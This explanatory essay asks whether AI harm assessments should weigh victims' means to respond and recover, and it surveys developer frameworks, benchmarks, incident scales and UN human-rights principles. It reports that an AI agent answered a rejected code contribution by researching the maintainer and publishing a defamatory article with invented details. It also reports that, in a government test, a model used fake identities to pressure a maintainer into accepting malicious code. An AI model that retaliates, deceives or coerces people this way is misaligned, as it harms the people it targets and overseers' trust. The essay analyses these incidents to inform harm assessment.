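# Whether AI harm assessments should weigh victims by their capacity to respond and recover

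## What a harm assessment is and where the victim enters it

A harm assessment is a structured judgement, made to set priorities, of how bad a harm is or would be and how likely it is. AI developers use harm assessments to decide what to test before they release a model and which requests the model should refuse. Platforms use them to decide which posts to remove first, and regulators use them to decide which events companies must report. Assessors usually start from the type of harm, such as a false accusation, a fraud or a sexual deepfake (a fabricated sexual image of a real person). But the same type of harm can pass quickly for a victim with an audience, a lawyer and savings, and ruin one without them. Whether assessors should account for that difference, and at which step, affects all of these decisions.

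### The case of Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which outside contributions go into the code. AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had made it easy to send such projects poor code in bulk, so matplotlib had begun to require a human who understood the code to vouch for each contribution. In February 2026, an agent with the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh rejected it under that rule. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, describes what happened next. The agent went through his past contributions, searched the web for information about him, and published an article called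 "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

The article attributed the rejection to insecurity, claiming that Shambaugh had seen a machine do his kind of work, felt threatened, and "tried to protect his little fiefdom". It called the decision prejudice, argued that he was a hypocrite, and included details that the model had made up.

Shambaugh spent hours that same day drafting a reply, and posted it on 12 February. Reporters then covered the story, including two from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Elizabeth Spiers wrote a *New York Times* column about it. The technology site Ars Technica also published an article, which included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. He pointed this out on his blog. Within days the site had admitted the error and removed the article, and its reporter had apologised.

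In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These comments appeared mostly where someone had linked the agent's article directly, and less where people had read his own post or the full exchange on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The fraction deserves little weight because it is his impression of the threads he happened to read, but the pattern suggests that his post persuaded the people who read it.

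The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, archived by the AI Incident Database, the operator called the project a "social experiment", denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

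By his own account, he did not lose much. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the article had not bothered him personally, that he had never been afraid, and that he did not consider it libellous. He worried about readers who came away with the wrong opinion, and about what the same tools could do to other people. Some commentators thought that even the word "bullying" went too far. Gizmodo made that complaint in its headline, *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*, and the Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) treated the *Wall Street Journal* story as part of a wider fight over AI's reputation.

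Shambaugh attributed the mild outcome partly to preparation. In the third of The Shamblog's posts, he explained that he already knew the author was a machine, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might turn up at his door. He had removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also had the time and skill to publish a counter-narrative the same day. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. Spiers drew the same conclusion in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, writing that Shambaugh "just happened to be well enough equipped".

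Suppose the agent had instead published the same 1,100 words about a bookkeeper who moderates a hobby forum in the evenings, is looking for a new job, has no blog and has never heard of AI agents. We cannot tell from the Shambaugh case what would have happened.

The bookkeeper may be harmed more. She might mistake the agent for an angry human and be frightened. Anyone who searched for her name would find the accusation without a reply, and Shambaugh saw readers side with the agent when no reply appeared beside its accusation. He also worried that a future employer would ask ChatGPT to review his application and get back the agent's version of events. That worry is much more immediate for someone already looking for a job.

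But the bookkeeper might also have fared better. Having an audience let Shambaugh answer the accusation, but his reply and the press coverage are also a large part of why so many people heard of the article. An attack on an unknown bookkeeper might have reached a dozen readers and been forgotten. It is plausible that the bookkeeper would have suffered more, but that depends on who those dozen readers are. A general rule that people with fewer resources always suffer more would need better evidence than this comparison.

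### The parts of an assessment

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), describe risk as a function of two things: the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In the simplest version the assessor multiplies them, so that a 1-in-100 chance of losing $10,000 ranks level with a 1-in-10 chance of losing $1,000. The paper also draws on more than 30 existing frameworks and legal instruments for a list of the features by which people classify harms. Assessments of harm to individuals lean mainly on these:

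- Type of harm: physical, psychological, reputational, financial, or a violation of rights. The attack on Shambaugh was reputational.
- Severity: how bad the harm is if it happens, apart from how likely it is. Scales run from words (minor, major, critical) to numbers.
- Likelihood. For a harm that has already happened this is settled, and the assessor asks instead how likely a repeat is.
- Number affected. This is less obvious than it looks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), its record of the Shambaugh case, lists him among the harmed parties along with open-source maintainers, matplotlib users and GitHub users in general. The count is either one or many millions.
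- Duration: whether the effects last days or years, and whether small harms add up.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm.

In practice, assessors often combine duration, reversibility and even the number of people affected into a single severity score. But duration and reversibility depend on the victim as well as the type of harm. A thief who takes $1,000 from someone with savings causes a loss that is over by the next payday. The same theft from someone whose rent is due can lead to an eviction, which lasts much longer and is much harder to undo. An assessor who gives "theft of $1,000" the same score for everybody is implicitly assuming a typical victim. A score given to a type of harm regardless of who suffers it is a base score. A rule that raises or lowers that score because of some feature of the case, such as who the victim is, is a severity modifier.

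Every harm score informs a decision, and how much the assessor can know about the victim depends on the decision. Developers use scores to plan red teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find out what harmful behaviour they can get from it. They report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its abilities, tests and known risks. To keep the results comparable, they use a risk taxonomy, which sorts the harms a system might cause into categories. Because there is no actual victim at this stage, assessors can only guess what kinds of people misuse would harm.

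The next decision is whether to refuse a request. When someone asks a model to write an attack on a named person, the model has only the request and perhaps a name to go on. Removal comes later, when a moderator applies a content policy, the set of rules on what users may post or what a model may produce. By then there is a real target, who may have filed the complaint. Incident reporting comes last. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines it as the collection of information about safety- and rights-related events that these systems cause. Whoever files the report may know how the victim has fared since. A rule about victims' resources that makes sense for an incident report could therefore be useless to a red team, which has no actual victim to ask about her savings.

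### What current frameworks record about the victim

Existing frameworks already include the victim. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, breaks an AI harm into four components: the AI system, the affected entity, the harm event (or potential harm), and the link between the system and the harm. The affected entity can be a person, a group, a company or a place. CSET also describes cascading harm, in which one harm causes another. Its example is the risk-scoring system with which the Dutch tax authority wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped the payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. A family with large savings might have managed until somebody corrected the mistake, so the second harm depended on what the family had. The framework covers the debt but has no separate component for the lack of savings that turned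 the stopped payments into debt.

Other schemes sort victims more finely, but by kind. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) classifies victims, from individuals, communities and institutions to non-human life and abstract norms, and sets out how different ethical theories weight each class. On this account, utilitarianism gives most weight to aggregate harm to groups and ecosystems, while rights-based ethics stresses individuals and marginalised populations. Shambaugh and the bookkeeper are both living individuals, so they fall into the same class. *AI Harmonics* (2025) assigns each stakeholder group its own severity value, ranks the groups from least to most severely harmed, and measures how far the incidents in each harm category concentrate along that ranking. The victim's group therefore affects the result, but two members of the same group with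 very different means get the same value.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a reporting form with 29 criteria, reduced from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory, including severity and harm type. Optional fields cover economic losses, the number of people affected, compensation, remediation, and the kind of stakeholder, such as consumers, children or workers. Someone who filled in the form for Shambaugh and again for the bookkeeper on the day of the attack would give the same answer in nearly every field. A submitter could mention the victim's circumstances in the free-text description, but the form has no specific field for them.

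The OECD work takes account of the means of those harmed only at the very top of its scale. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". They took the idea from the United Nations and Red Cross definitions of a disaster. By this definition, the same event could be a disaster in a poor town but only a serious incident in a rich one. Emergency planners evidently find this workable for communities. The definition does not show that it would work for individuals, whose resources are more private and harder to see, but it does give the basic idea a precedent in harm classification.

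### Three kinds of resource

A victim's resources can help them answer, obtain a remedy or absorb a loss. Resources for answering include an audience, a press contact, the skill to write a convincing reply, and enough knowledge to understand what has happened. Resources for obtaining a remedy include a lawyer, the money and patience for a lawsuit, and a contact at the platform who will take a complaint seriously. Together these make up the capacity to respond. Resources for absorbing a loss include savings, good health, spare time, a secure job and people to lean on. These make up the capacity to recover, and they matter even when nobody answers or remedies the harm.

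A person can have plenty of one kind of capacity and little of another. Shambaugh was well able to answer, but means to obtain a remedy would have helped him less, because hardly any remedy was available against the operator. He told Weiss that tracing that person would have taken a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and even then would only "maybe" have produced a name. Shambaugh lacked recourse, meaning routes by which a victim can have a harm stopped, corrected or compensated. Recourse is external to the victim, so money can help someone use an existing route but does little where there is none. He did have recourse with Ars Technica, a named publisher with a reputation to protect, which corrected itself within days without his needing a lawyer.

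Vulnerability is easy to confuse with a lack of resources. It is a raised chance of being harmed, or of being harmed badly, because of one's condition or situation, and a lack of resources is only one possible source of it. A child with wealthy parents is vulnerable to grooming, and a software maintainer's job exposes them to angry contributors however much money they have. Working definitions often blend the two. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, rates users' vulnerability by how far their capacity for autonomous judgement is compromised. Its lowest level, "None", describes a user with adequate support systems and good coping capacity. One example at that level is a person who was in a bad car accident three years ago and still gets anxious on highways, but has improved a lot with a therapist's help. Including support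 makes sense for the study's purpose, since someone with support is probably harder to disempower. But when scoring harm, an assessor who raises a score for vulnerability and then raises it again for lack of support may be counting one fact twice.

Remediability is how fully the people harmed can be restored to their earlier position. It depends on the harm and on the remedies that exist, as well as on the person. A bank can return stolen money in full, though some victims may have no way of getting it to do so. No one can restore a life, however rich the victim was, and a celebrity with excellent lawyers may still be unable to remove every copy of a sexual deepfake from the internet.

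### Four claims

It helps to write down what an assessor is adding up. For each person whom a harm might reach, the contribution to the total is roughly

*p* × *L* × *w*

where *p* is the chance that the harm reaches that person, *L* is the size of the loss if it does, and *w* is the moral weight that the assessor gives to each unit of loss. An assessor who relies on a base score uses one *L* for everybody and sets *w* to 1. Resources could enter at any of the three letters, and people who say that harm assessments should "take account of the victim's situation" may have any of them in mind. That gives three separate claims, plus a fourth about practice:

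1. Fewer resources make the loss larger. This is a claim about *L*, and evidence on what happens to victims can support or refute it. If the bookkeeper loses a job offer over an accusation that Shambaugh could rebut, her loss is bigger in the ordinary sense.

2. Fewer resources make abuse likelier and less visible. This concerns *p*, and also the assessor's estimate of *p*. Perpetrators may prefer targets who cannot hit back. If those targets also complain less, the records will show fewer cases than there are, and an assessor who trusts the records will set *p* too low for the people most at risk.

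3. An equal loss carries more moral weight when the person who bears it is badly off. This extra *w* is a priority weight. It applies even after the assessor has measured *L* correctly, so data about victims cannot establish it. It needs an ethical argument.

4. A scoring system can use any of this well. Someone could accept the other three claims and reject this one, on the ground that moderators cannot see a stranger's savings, or that asking about them would be intrusive. Double counting is a further danger. An assessor might raise *L* because poverty makes a theft hurt more, and then raise *w* for the very same reason.

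## How AI developers and testers score severity

AI developers publish their most detailed severity tests for catastrophes. These tests count deaths, injuries and dollars across whole populations, so an attack on one person, whether Shambaugh or the bookkeeper, falls far below their thresholds. Developers and testers score smaller harms with looser lists of factors, benchmark weights and incident scales. Most of these score the type of harm or its setting, and give little or no weight to the victim's means to respond and recover.

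### Thresholds for catastrophe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which safeguards a model needs before release and, for the most dangerous abilities, during development. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives an ability its closest attention only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

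- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: in at least one plausible scenario, the harm reaches the threshold above.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker) with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
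- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the damage at once, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Three areas qualify in the April 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The last criterion comes closest to remediability, but the word "or" limits its role. A harm that people feel at once qualifies even if someone could repair it later, so the chance of repair matters only for slower harms. OpenAI also does not specify for whom a remedy must be feasible. If a slow harm has an expensive cure that a rich victim could buy and a poor one could not, it is unclear whether that harm is remediable. OpenAI seems to have society's means in mind rather than the individual's, since it warns in its entry on new biological agents of millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards".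 The OECD's definition of a disaster also concerns a whole society's capacity to respond.

A risk has to meet all five of the Preparedness Framework's criteria, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. With the formula *p* × *L* × *w*, a permanent loss to 500 people could outrank a temporary loss to 5,000. Under the framework, grave injuries to 500 people would not count as severe, however unlikely those people were to recover, unless the economic damage was enormous. In a footnote, OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the threshold.

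In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework's higher capability threshold, "Critical", to the company's Astra model.

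OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 40 times higher for deaths and at least 200 times higher in dollars.

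The phrase "single incident" matters when many people each lose a small amount. If fraudsters used a model to take $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but an assessor might count 200,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. A single hack that cost a bank $1.2 billion would clearly pass it. OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so it could still treat the frauds as a systemic risk, but the figures do not require it to.

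The part of the document closest to Shambaugh's case is "loss of control", where OpenAI includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The list does not include publishing a false accusation, although an agent that threatened to publish one unless its demands were met might be committing extortion.

OpenAI then sorts models into tiers. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public resources, or some material help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model can defeat many well-defended critical systems with little or no human direction. A model therefore rates higher for defeating stronger defences, the opposite of what a concern for victims' capacity to respond and recover might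 suggest. This makes sense as a measure of ability, because a model that can break into a well-defended system can presumably break into a poorly defended one too. But a model that was dangerous only to people with no defences would stay in a low tier, even if it hurt many of them.

Google DeepMind (2025) also assesses harm across populations. When it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, it described the concern as "expected harm at severe scale". The word "expected" means that probability counts as well as severity. The victim's situation plausibly matters a great deal in manipulation, since someone isolated and in debt may be easier to manipulate than someone with friends and savings. A threshold for total harm could reflect this only indirectly, if the people estimating that harm considered who the victims would be.

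### Lists and weights for smaller harms

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on catastrophic risks. The company explicitly leaves other concerns to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what people may do with its models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* reports that the company updated the scaling policy in February 2026. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, covers many of the same risks as OpenAI's governance document: cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

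For the wider range of harms, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* describes five areas of impact that Anthropic considers: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy. Within each, Anthropic looks at factors such as likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, how much the technology contributed, and how feasible mitigation is. An assessor could consider a victim's resources under several of these. "Affected populations" presumably means who the victims are, because "scale" already covers how many there are. Duration depends partly on savings and support. But the framework does not require the assessor to consider these resources. Two careful assessors could score the bookkeeper's case differently, one treating her job search as part of the economic impact and the other scoring a typical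 false accusation.

Benchmark designers need something more definite, because they have to turn severity into a number. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, measured bias in eight language models and gave more weight to bias where its consequences are worse. In many of their tests they changed only a detail such as a person's gender or ethnicity and checked whether the model's answer changed. They put nine applications into three tiers:

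- Severe, with a weight of 3: medical decisions, legal judgments, recruitment and mental health. Bias here can do irreversible physical, legal or psychological harm.
- Moderate, with a weight of 2: education, recommendations and translation. Disadvantages build up over time, but they are usually less immediate and easier to reverse.
- Mild, with a weight of 1: news summaries and general-purpose chatbots. Users can typically find the information elsewhere and understand the system's limits.

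A model's total is the weighted average of its fairness scores, multiplied by 100. If *s* is the score on each dataset and *w* the weight of its tier, the total is 100 × Σ*ws* / Σ*w*. (This *w* is a severity weight and has nothing to do with the moral weight in the earlier formula.)

Mekky and colleagues put chatbots as a whole in the mild tier, the lowest, because they assume that users typically have access to other sources. That access is part of a person's capacity to respond to a bad answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice because they cannot afford a lawyer may have no good alternative and no way to tell that the answer is wrong. The paper notes that the tiers involve subjective judgement and that some uses, such as medical translation, would belong in the severe tier. But this adjustment depends only on the use, so two people with the same use would still get the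 same weight.

The weights change the scores less than Mekky and colleagues report. They give GPT-4.1 a score of 60.3 unweighted and 47.5 weighted, but the plain average of the twelve scores they print for it is about 48.6. The weights therefore explain only about one point of the fall, and the rest must come from some other difference in how they calculated the two totals. Adding the weights to a ranking of all eight models by plain average swaps second and third place and changes little else. Half of the twelve datasets were already in the severe tier, so most of the total came from them either way. A modifier for victims' resources could also make little difference. If it raised nearly every score by a similar amount, it would complicate the assessment without changing anyone's priorities.

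*HALF* gives each application a base score, while *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* scores types of harm by how directly each of eleven ethical theories condemns them. Physical or medical harm averages 2.91 out of 3. Reputational or identity harm averages 2.09, because four of the theories object to reputational harm only under certain conditions. The taxonomy also treats reversibility and duration as attributes that change how severe a harm is. The victim's means could affect severity through these attributes, since a false accusation lasts longer for someone who cannot get it corrected.

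### Incident scales

Incident scales could in principle take more account of who suffered, because an assessor rating a past harm doesn't have to imagine a typical victim. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates every case in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, each on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Ten of the categories come from CSET's taxonomy. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The last of these gives one especially vulnerable group its own category, which makes a victim's age part of the classification.

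A language model rates incidents from reports submitted by members of the public and experts. MIT states that the system agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is decent evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary. But neither the model nor the experts can score what the reports leave out, and a news story about a deepfake may well not mention whether the victim had savings. MIT also warns that voluntary reporting skews the sample, and that the scale rates incidents one at a time and so misses harms that build up over many events. "Negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of the relevant type, so the scale would not distinguish a victim who told nobody from a person who did not suffer.

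Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out whether the rules for passing incidents up to higher authorities catch the ones they should. They drew on AI laws and on older rules in fields such as public health and finance to build a framework of eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
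3. Is it one of a few events that always escalate, such as AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or the developer losing control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What category of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
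7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for support or shared information, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The team applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at what point each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". These labels are a poor guide to how much anyone suffered. One of the discarded cases was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The team discarded it because AI might have helped detect the danger but was not one of the causes.

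Gomez and colleagues classified the attack on Shambaugh, another of the ten, as loss of control and rated it "alert". The rating would probably be the same if the bookkeeper were the victim, even if she lost a job over the article, because one person's lost job rarely calls for international coordination.

The team started from 27 possible features of an incident, none of which was the victim's age, health or means. They considered a lack of capacity only as a reason for countries to coordinate. They assess irreversibility in four layers: whether people can contain the problem, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. No layer covers whether an individual can recover. That is reasonable in a tool for deciding when governments should contact each other, but it would be a mistake to use the tool unchanged to decide which victims need help first.

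The test exposed a problem with the severity scale. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit its written descriptions of the levels, so two of the incidents reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. In one, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, roughly 500,000 people a week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The scale also had no way to add up harms across categories.

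Those results are hard to reconcile with another finding in the same paper. Once assessors had grouped the individual events together, both incidents escalated by meeting the severity criterion, which requires Level 4. Perhaps the assessors relied on their own judgement where the written descriptions fell short. If so, the escalation depended on who was using the framework, and other assessors might not have escalated these incidents.

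The lack of a total score across categories could matter a good deal for victims with few resources. Suppose the bookkeeper loses sleep, then a job offer, then her flat. Each loss might get a Level 3 in its own category, and no score would reflect that all three happened to one person. Shambaugh's losses were more likely to stay in one category, since he could answer the article before it harmed him in other ways. A scale that uses only the highest category score would then understate the difference between them, even if the assessor knew everything about both.

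Gomez and colleagues conclude that existing severity scales do not adjust for who suffers the harm. They compare a sexual deepfake of a child with one of an adult, and also give the example of a chatbot that reinforces delusions in a user who already has psychosis. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental-health risk, but do not use this information when they score incidents. They recommend a modifier for vulnerability. The examples concern age and health, so they do not show that an assessor should also consider a victim's access to money, legal help or an audience, although the general argument that the same content can harm some people more than others would apply to those too.

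The evidence for a modifier is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The team lists the presence of a vulnerability modifier among the details it varied but reports no result for it, so we do not know how often a modifier would have changed an outcome. The sample of ten incidents is also small, and the team acknowledges that other assessors might have made different judgements.

Developers can adjust severity scores for a victim's capacity to cope much more easily when the victim is a user than when the victim is a third party. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment in chatbot conversations, rated users' support and coping capacity from what they had written to the model. The target of a deepfake or a fabricated article has usually written nothing to the model. A developer that used only the information it already had would therefore produce detailed scores for harm to users and crude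 ones for harm to everyone else.

### How officials described a failed attack

In July 2026, an AI agent targeted another maintainer, this time during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". It worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had interacted with, and it contacted other affected parties.

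Both AISI and Anthropic, which made the model, published further analyses in October. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reported that AISI again said the incident caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also found that the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The strong language therefore described the model's behaviour, and the maintainer appeared mainly as the person who stopped it. The Shambaugh case was treated similarly. In a post on its research from the summer of 2026, Anthropic called it "a real-world warning sign" about agents and described the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh.

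"No real-world harm" is probably a fair description if harm means lasting damage. But AISI did not describe in its summary how the maintainer felt about the episode or how much time it took. Shambaugh spent hours on his reply, and finding out that several strangers were one machine could be unsettling. These effects are small, but an assessor could tell whether they are larger for some people than for others only if somebody recorded them.

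AISI wrote that several of the attempts came close to succeeding and that they were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The outcome therefore depended on the target's capacity to respond. A tired volunteer, or one who had never heard of AI agents, might have approved the code. An assessor who scored only what happened would give the attack a low score because this maintainer was careful, but a high score if the maintainer had been careless. That is the right result for deciding who needs help, but it is misleading for deciding how dangerous the model is, since the model did the same thing in both cases. AISI avoided this problem by also assessing each event's potential to cause harm.

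### The schemes compared

The table shows how five of these schemes treat the features of a harm that depend most on its victims. The last column concerns recourse for the individual victim.

| Scheme | Number affected | Reversibility | Vulnerability | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes: thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Only for harms that are not immediate | No | No, only whether feasible remedies exist |
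| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes: more than 50 deaths in one incident | Not in the definition | No | No |
| Anthropic's harm factors, per Enterprise AI World | Yes, as "scale" | Partly, through duration and feasibility of mitigation | Possibly, through "affected populations" | Not a listed factor |
| *HALF*, by Mekky and colleagues | No | Yes, as typical for the application | Not in the weights | Partly: users' alternatives help define the mild tier |
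| Escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Yes, as part of severity | Yes, for systems and societies | No, though they recommend adding it | No, though gaps in countries' capacity count |

### The case for leaving the victim out

When a harm reaches thousands of people, assessors have a good mathematical reason to ignore individual circumstances. The total loss is the number of victims multiplied by their average loss. Suppose the standard deviation of losses across people is as large as the mean. If a disaster strikes 5,000 people at random, their average loss will still usually be within about 3% of the population average, so an assessor who uses that average for everybody loses almost no accuracy. For a single victim, the same figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

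This works only if the harm strikes at random. The Dutch childcare-benefit system wrongly flagged thousands of families, all of whom received the benefit and many of whom depended on it. Adding more such families would not have brought their average loss closer to that of the general population. So a threshold for catastrophes can safely ignore who the victims are when a pandemic might reach anyone, but this is less safe when a faulty system is used on people who receive benefits. Another weakness of thresholds in dollars is that they count a lost dollar the same whoever loses it.

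Simple scales are also easier to apply consistently. *AI Harmonics* cites earlier work that found that people who enter cases in the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they lack information. The paper therefore asks assessors only to rank harms, not to assign exact numbers. Asking about the victim's savings would give assessors one more thing to guess. If they already disagree by a whole level, that disagreement could obscure the effect of a half-level modifier. Gomez and colleagues left the attacker's intent out of their criteria partly because assessors can rarely establish it early in an incident, and a victim's means would often be hard to establish too. They also observe that developers are usually the ones who see the hazard, while the people who could judge the harm do not see what triggered it.

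However, assessors can be consistent and still be wrong. Averaging the scores of several assessors reduces error when they disagree at random, but it can't correct an error they all share. For example, if they all give the theft of $1,000 the same score because the scale doesn't account for whether the victim can still pay rent, they will misjudge the harm to a tenant who faces eviction.

The argument from consistency is strongest for tests of models. If one laboratory imagines Shambaugh as the target of a fabricated article and another imagines the bookkeeper, their scores will differ even if their models behave identically. Testers can solve this by choosing the same typical victim in advance. They could also choose two, one with resources and one without, and still compare models fairly.

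## How law and human rights standards count the chance of remedy

AI developers mostly score a harm without considering whether its victims could get it put right. Human rights standards have counted the chance of remedy as part of a harm's severity since 2011, and European lawmakers have written versions of this idea into their rules for AI and online platforms. But the texts differ on what makes a harm hard to remedy, and few of them clearly count a victim's lack of money or legal help.

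### Scale, scope and irremediable character

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on how states and companies should prevent and repair the harm that businesses do. They are not binding law, but the UN expects every company to follow them. Under Principle 14, a company judges the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN's official guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains the terms:

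- Scale is how grave the harm is. (Anthropic apparently uses the same word for the number of people affected.)
- Scope is how many people it affects.
- Irremediable character means "any limits on the ability to restore those affected" to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one.

A harm can be severe on any one of these grounds. Compensation counts only as far as it restores people to their previous situation, so a payment that covers a dismissed worker's lost wages may not be enough if she still has no career. The test also concerns the people affected, whereas OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion doesn't specify for whom a remedy must be feasible.

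Under Principle 24, companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make irremediable. The guide's example is a company that unfairly dismisses workers and takes a long time to respond. The workers may have to move away to find other jobs, which makes it harder to reinstate them. A delay that a worker with six months of savings can wait out could make the harm irremediable for a worker with none, who has to take the first job she finds. The UN does not say so explicitly, but a company following the rule would need some idea of how long the people affected could wait.

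The guide also does not rank harms by multiplying probability by severity. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a permanent harm that it rates at 50, and an 80% chance of a repairable harm that it rates at 1. The products are 0.5 and 0.8, so multiplication puts the repairable harm first. Under the UN guide, the company would probably start with the permanent harm, because a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm less priority. Taken literally, this rule would put a one-in-a-billion chance of a death ahead of almost anything repairable. The guide avoids that result by allowing probability to affect the order "in some circumstances", but it does not specify how much.

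Principle 18 directly challenges base scores. The United Nations says the purpose of an assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people". Companies should consult those people where they can, and pay special attention to groups at heightened risk of vulnerability. The guide's examples of such groups are children, women, indigenous peoples and minorities. Poor people are not among them, although the list is open.

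The UN human rights office has since applied the principles to AI. Its B-Tech project produced a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* describes as a tool for developers and for companies that deploy the technology. A taxonomy can help a developer find the rights a chatbot might affect, but the developer would still have to judge how severe each risk is. The office also reported in 2026 on what states should do. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office warned that opaque systems and complex supply chains make harms harder to see, explain or challenge. It recommended that people have a right to contest AI-assisted decisions, with access to human review and effective remedies.

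### What "irremediable" can mean

A harm may go without a remedy because of its nature, the legal system, or the victim's circumstances. A death cannot be undone. A false accusation can be corrected, but the law may give the victim no claim, or she may have a good claim but no money for a lawyer.

A law can place a duty on an agency without giving people a right they can invoke. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in a study of 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, with North Carolina as the main case. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same framework creates no enforceable right. An assessor who treated that duty as recourse would overstate what residents could do if an agency ignored it. The paper also describes how the US federal government replaced its own rules in April 2025. Agencies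 still had to offer an appeal but no longer had to give notice that they had used AI, and people are unlikely to appeal against an AI error if they do not know that AI was involved.

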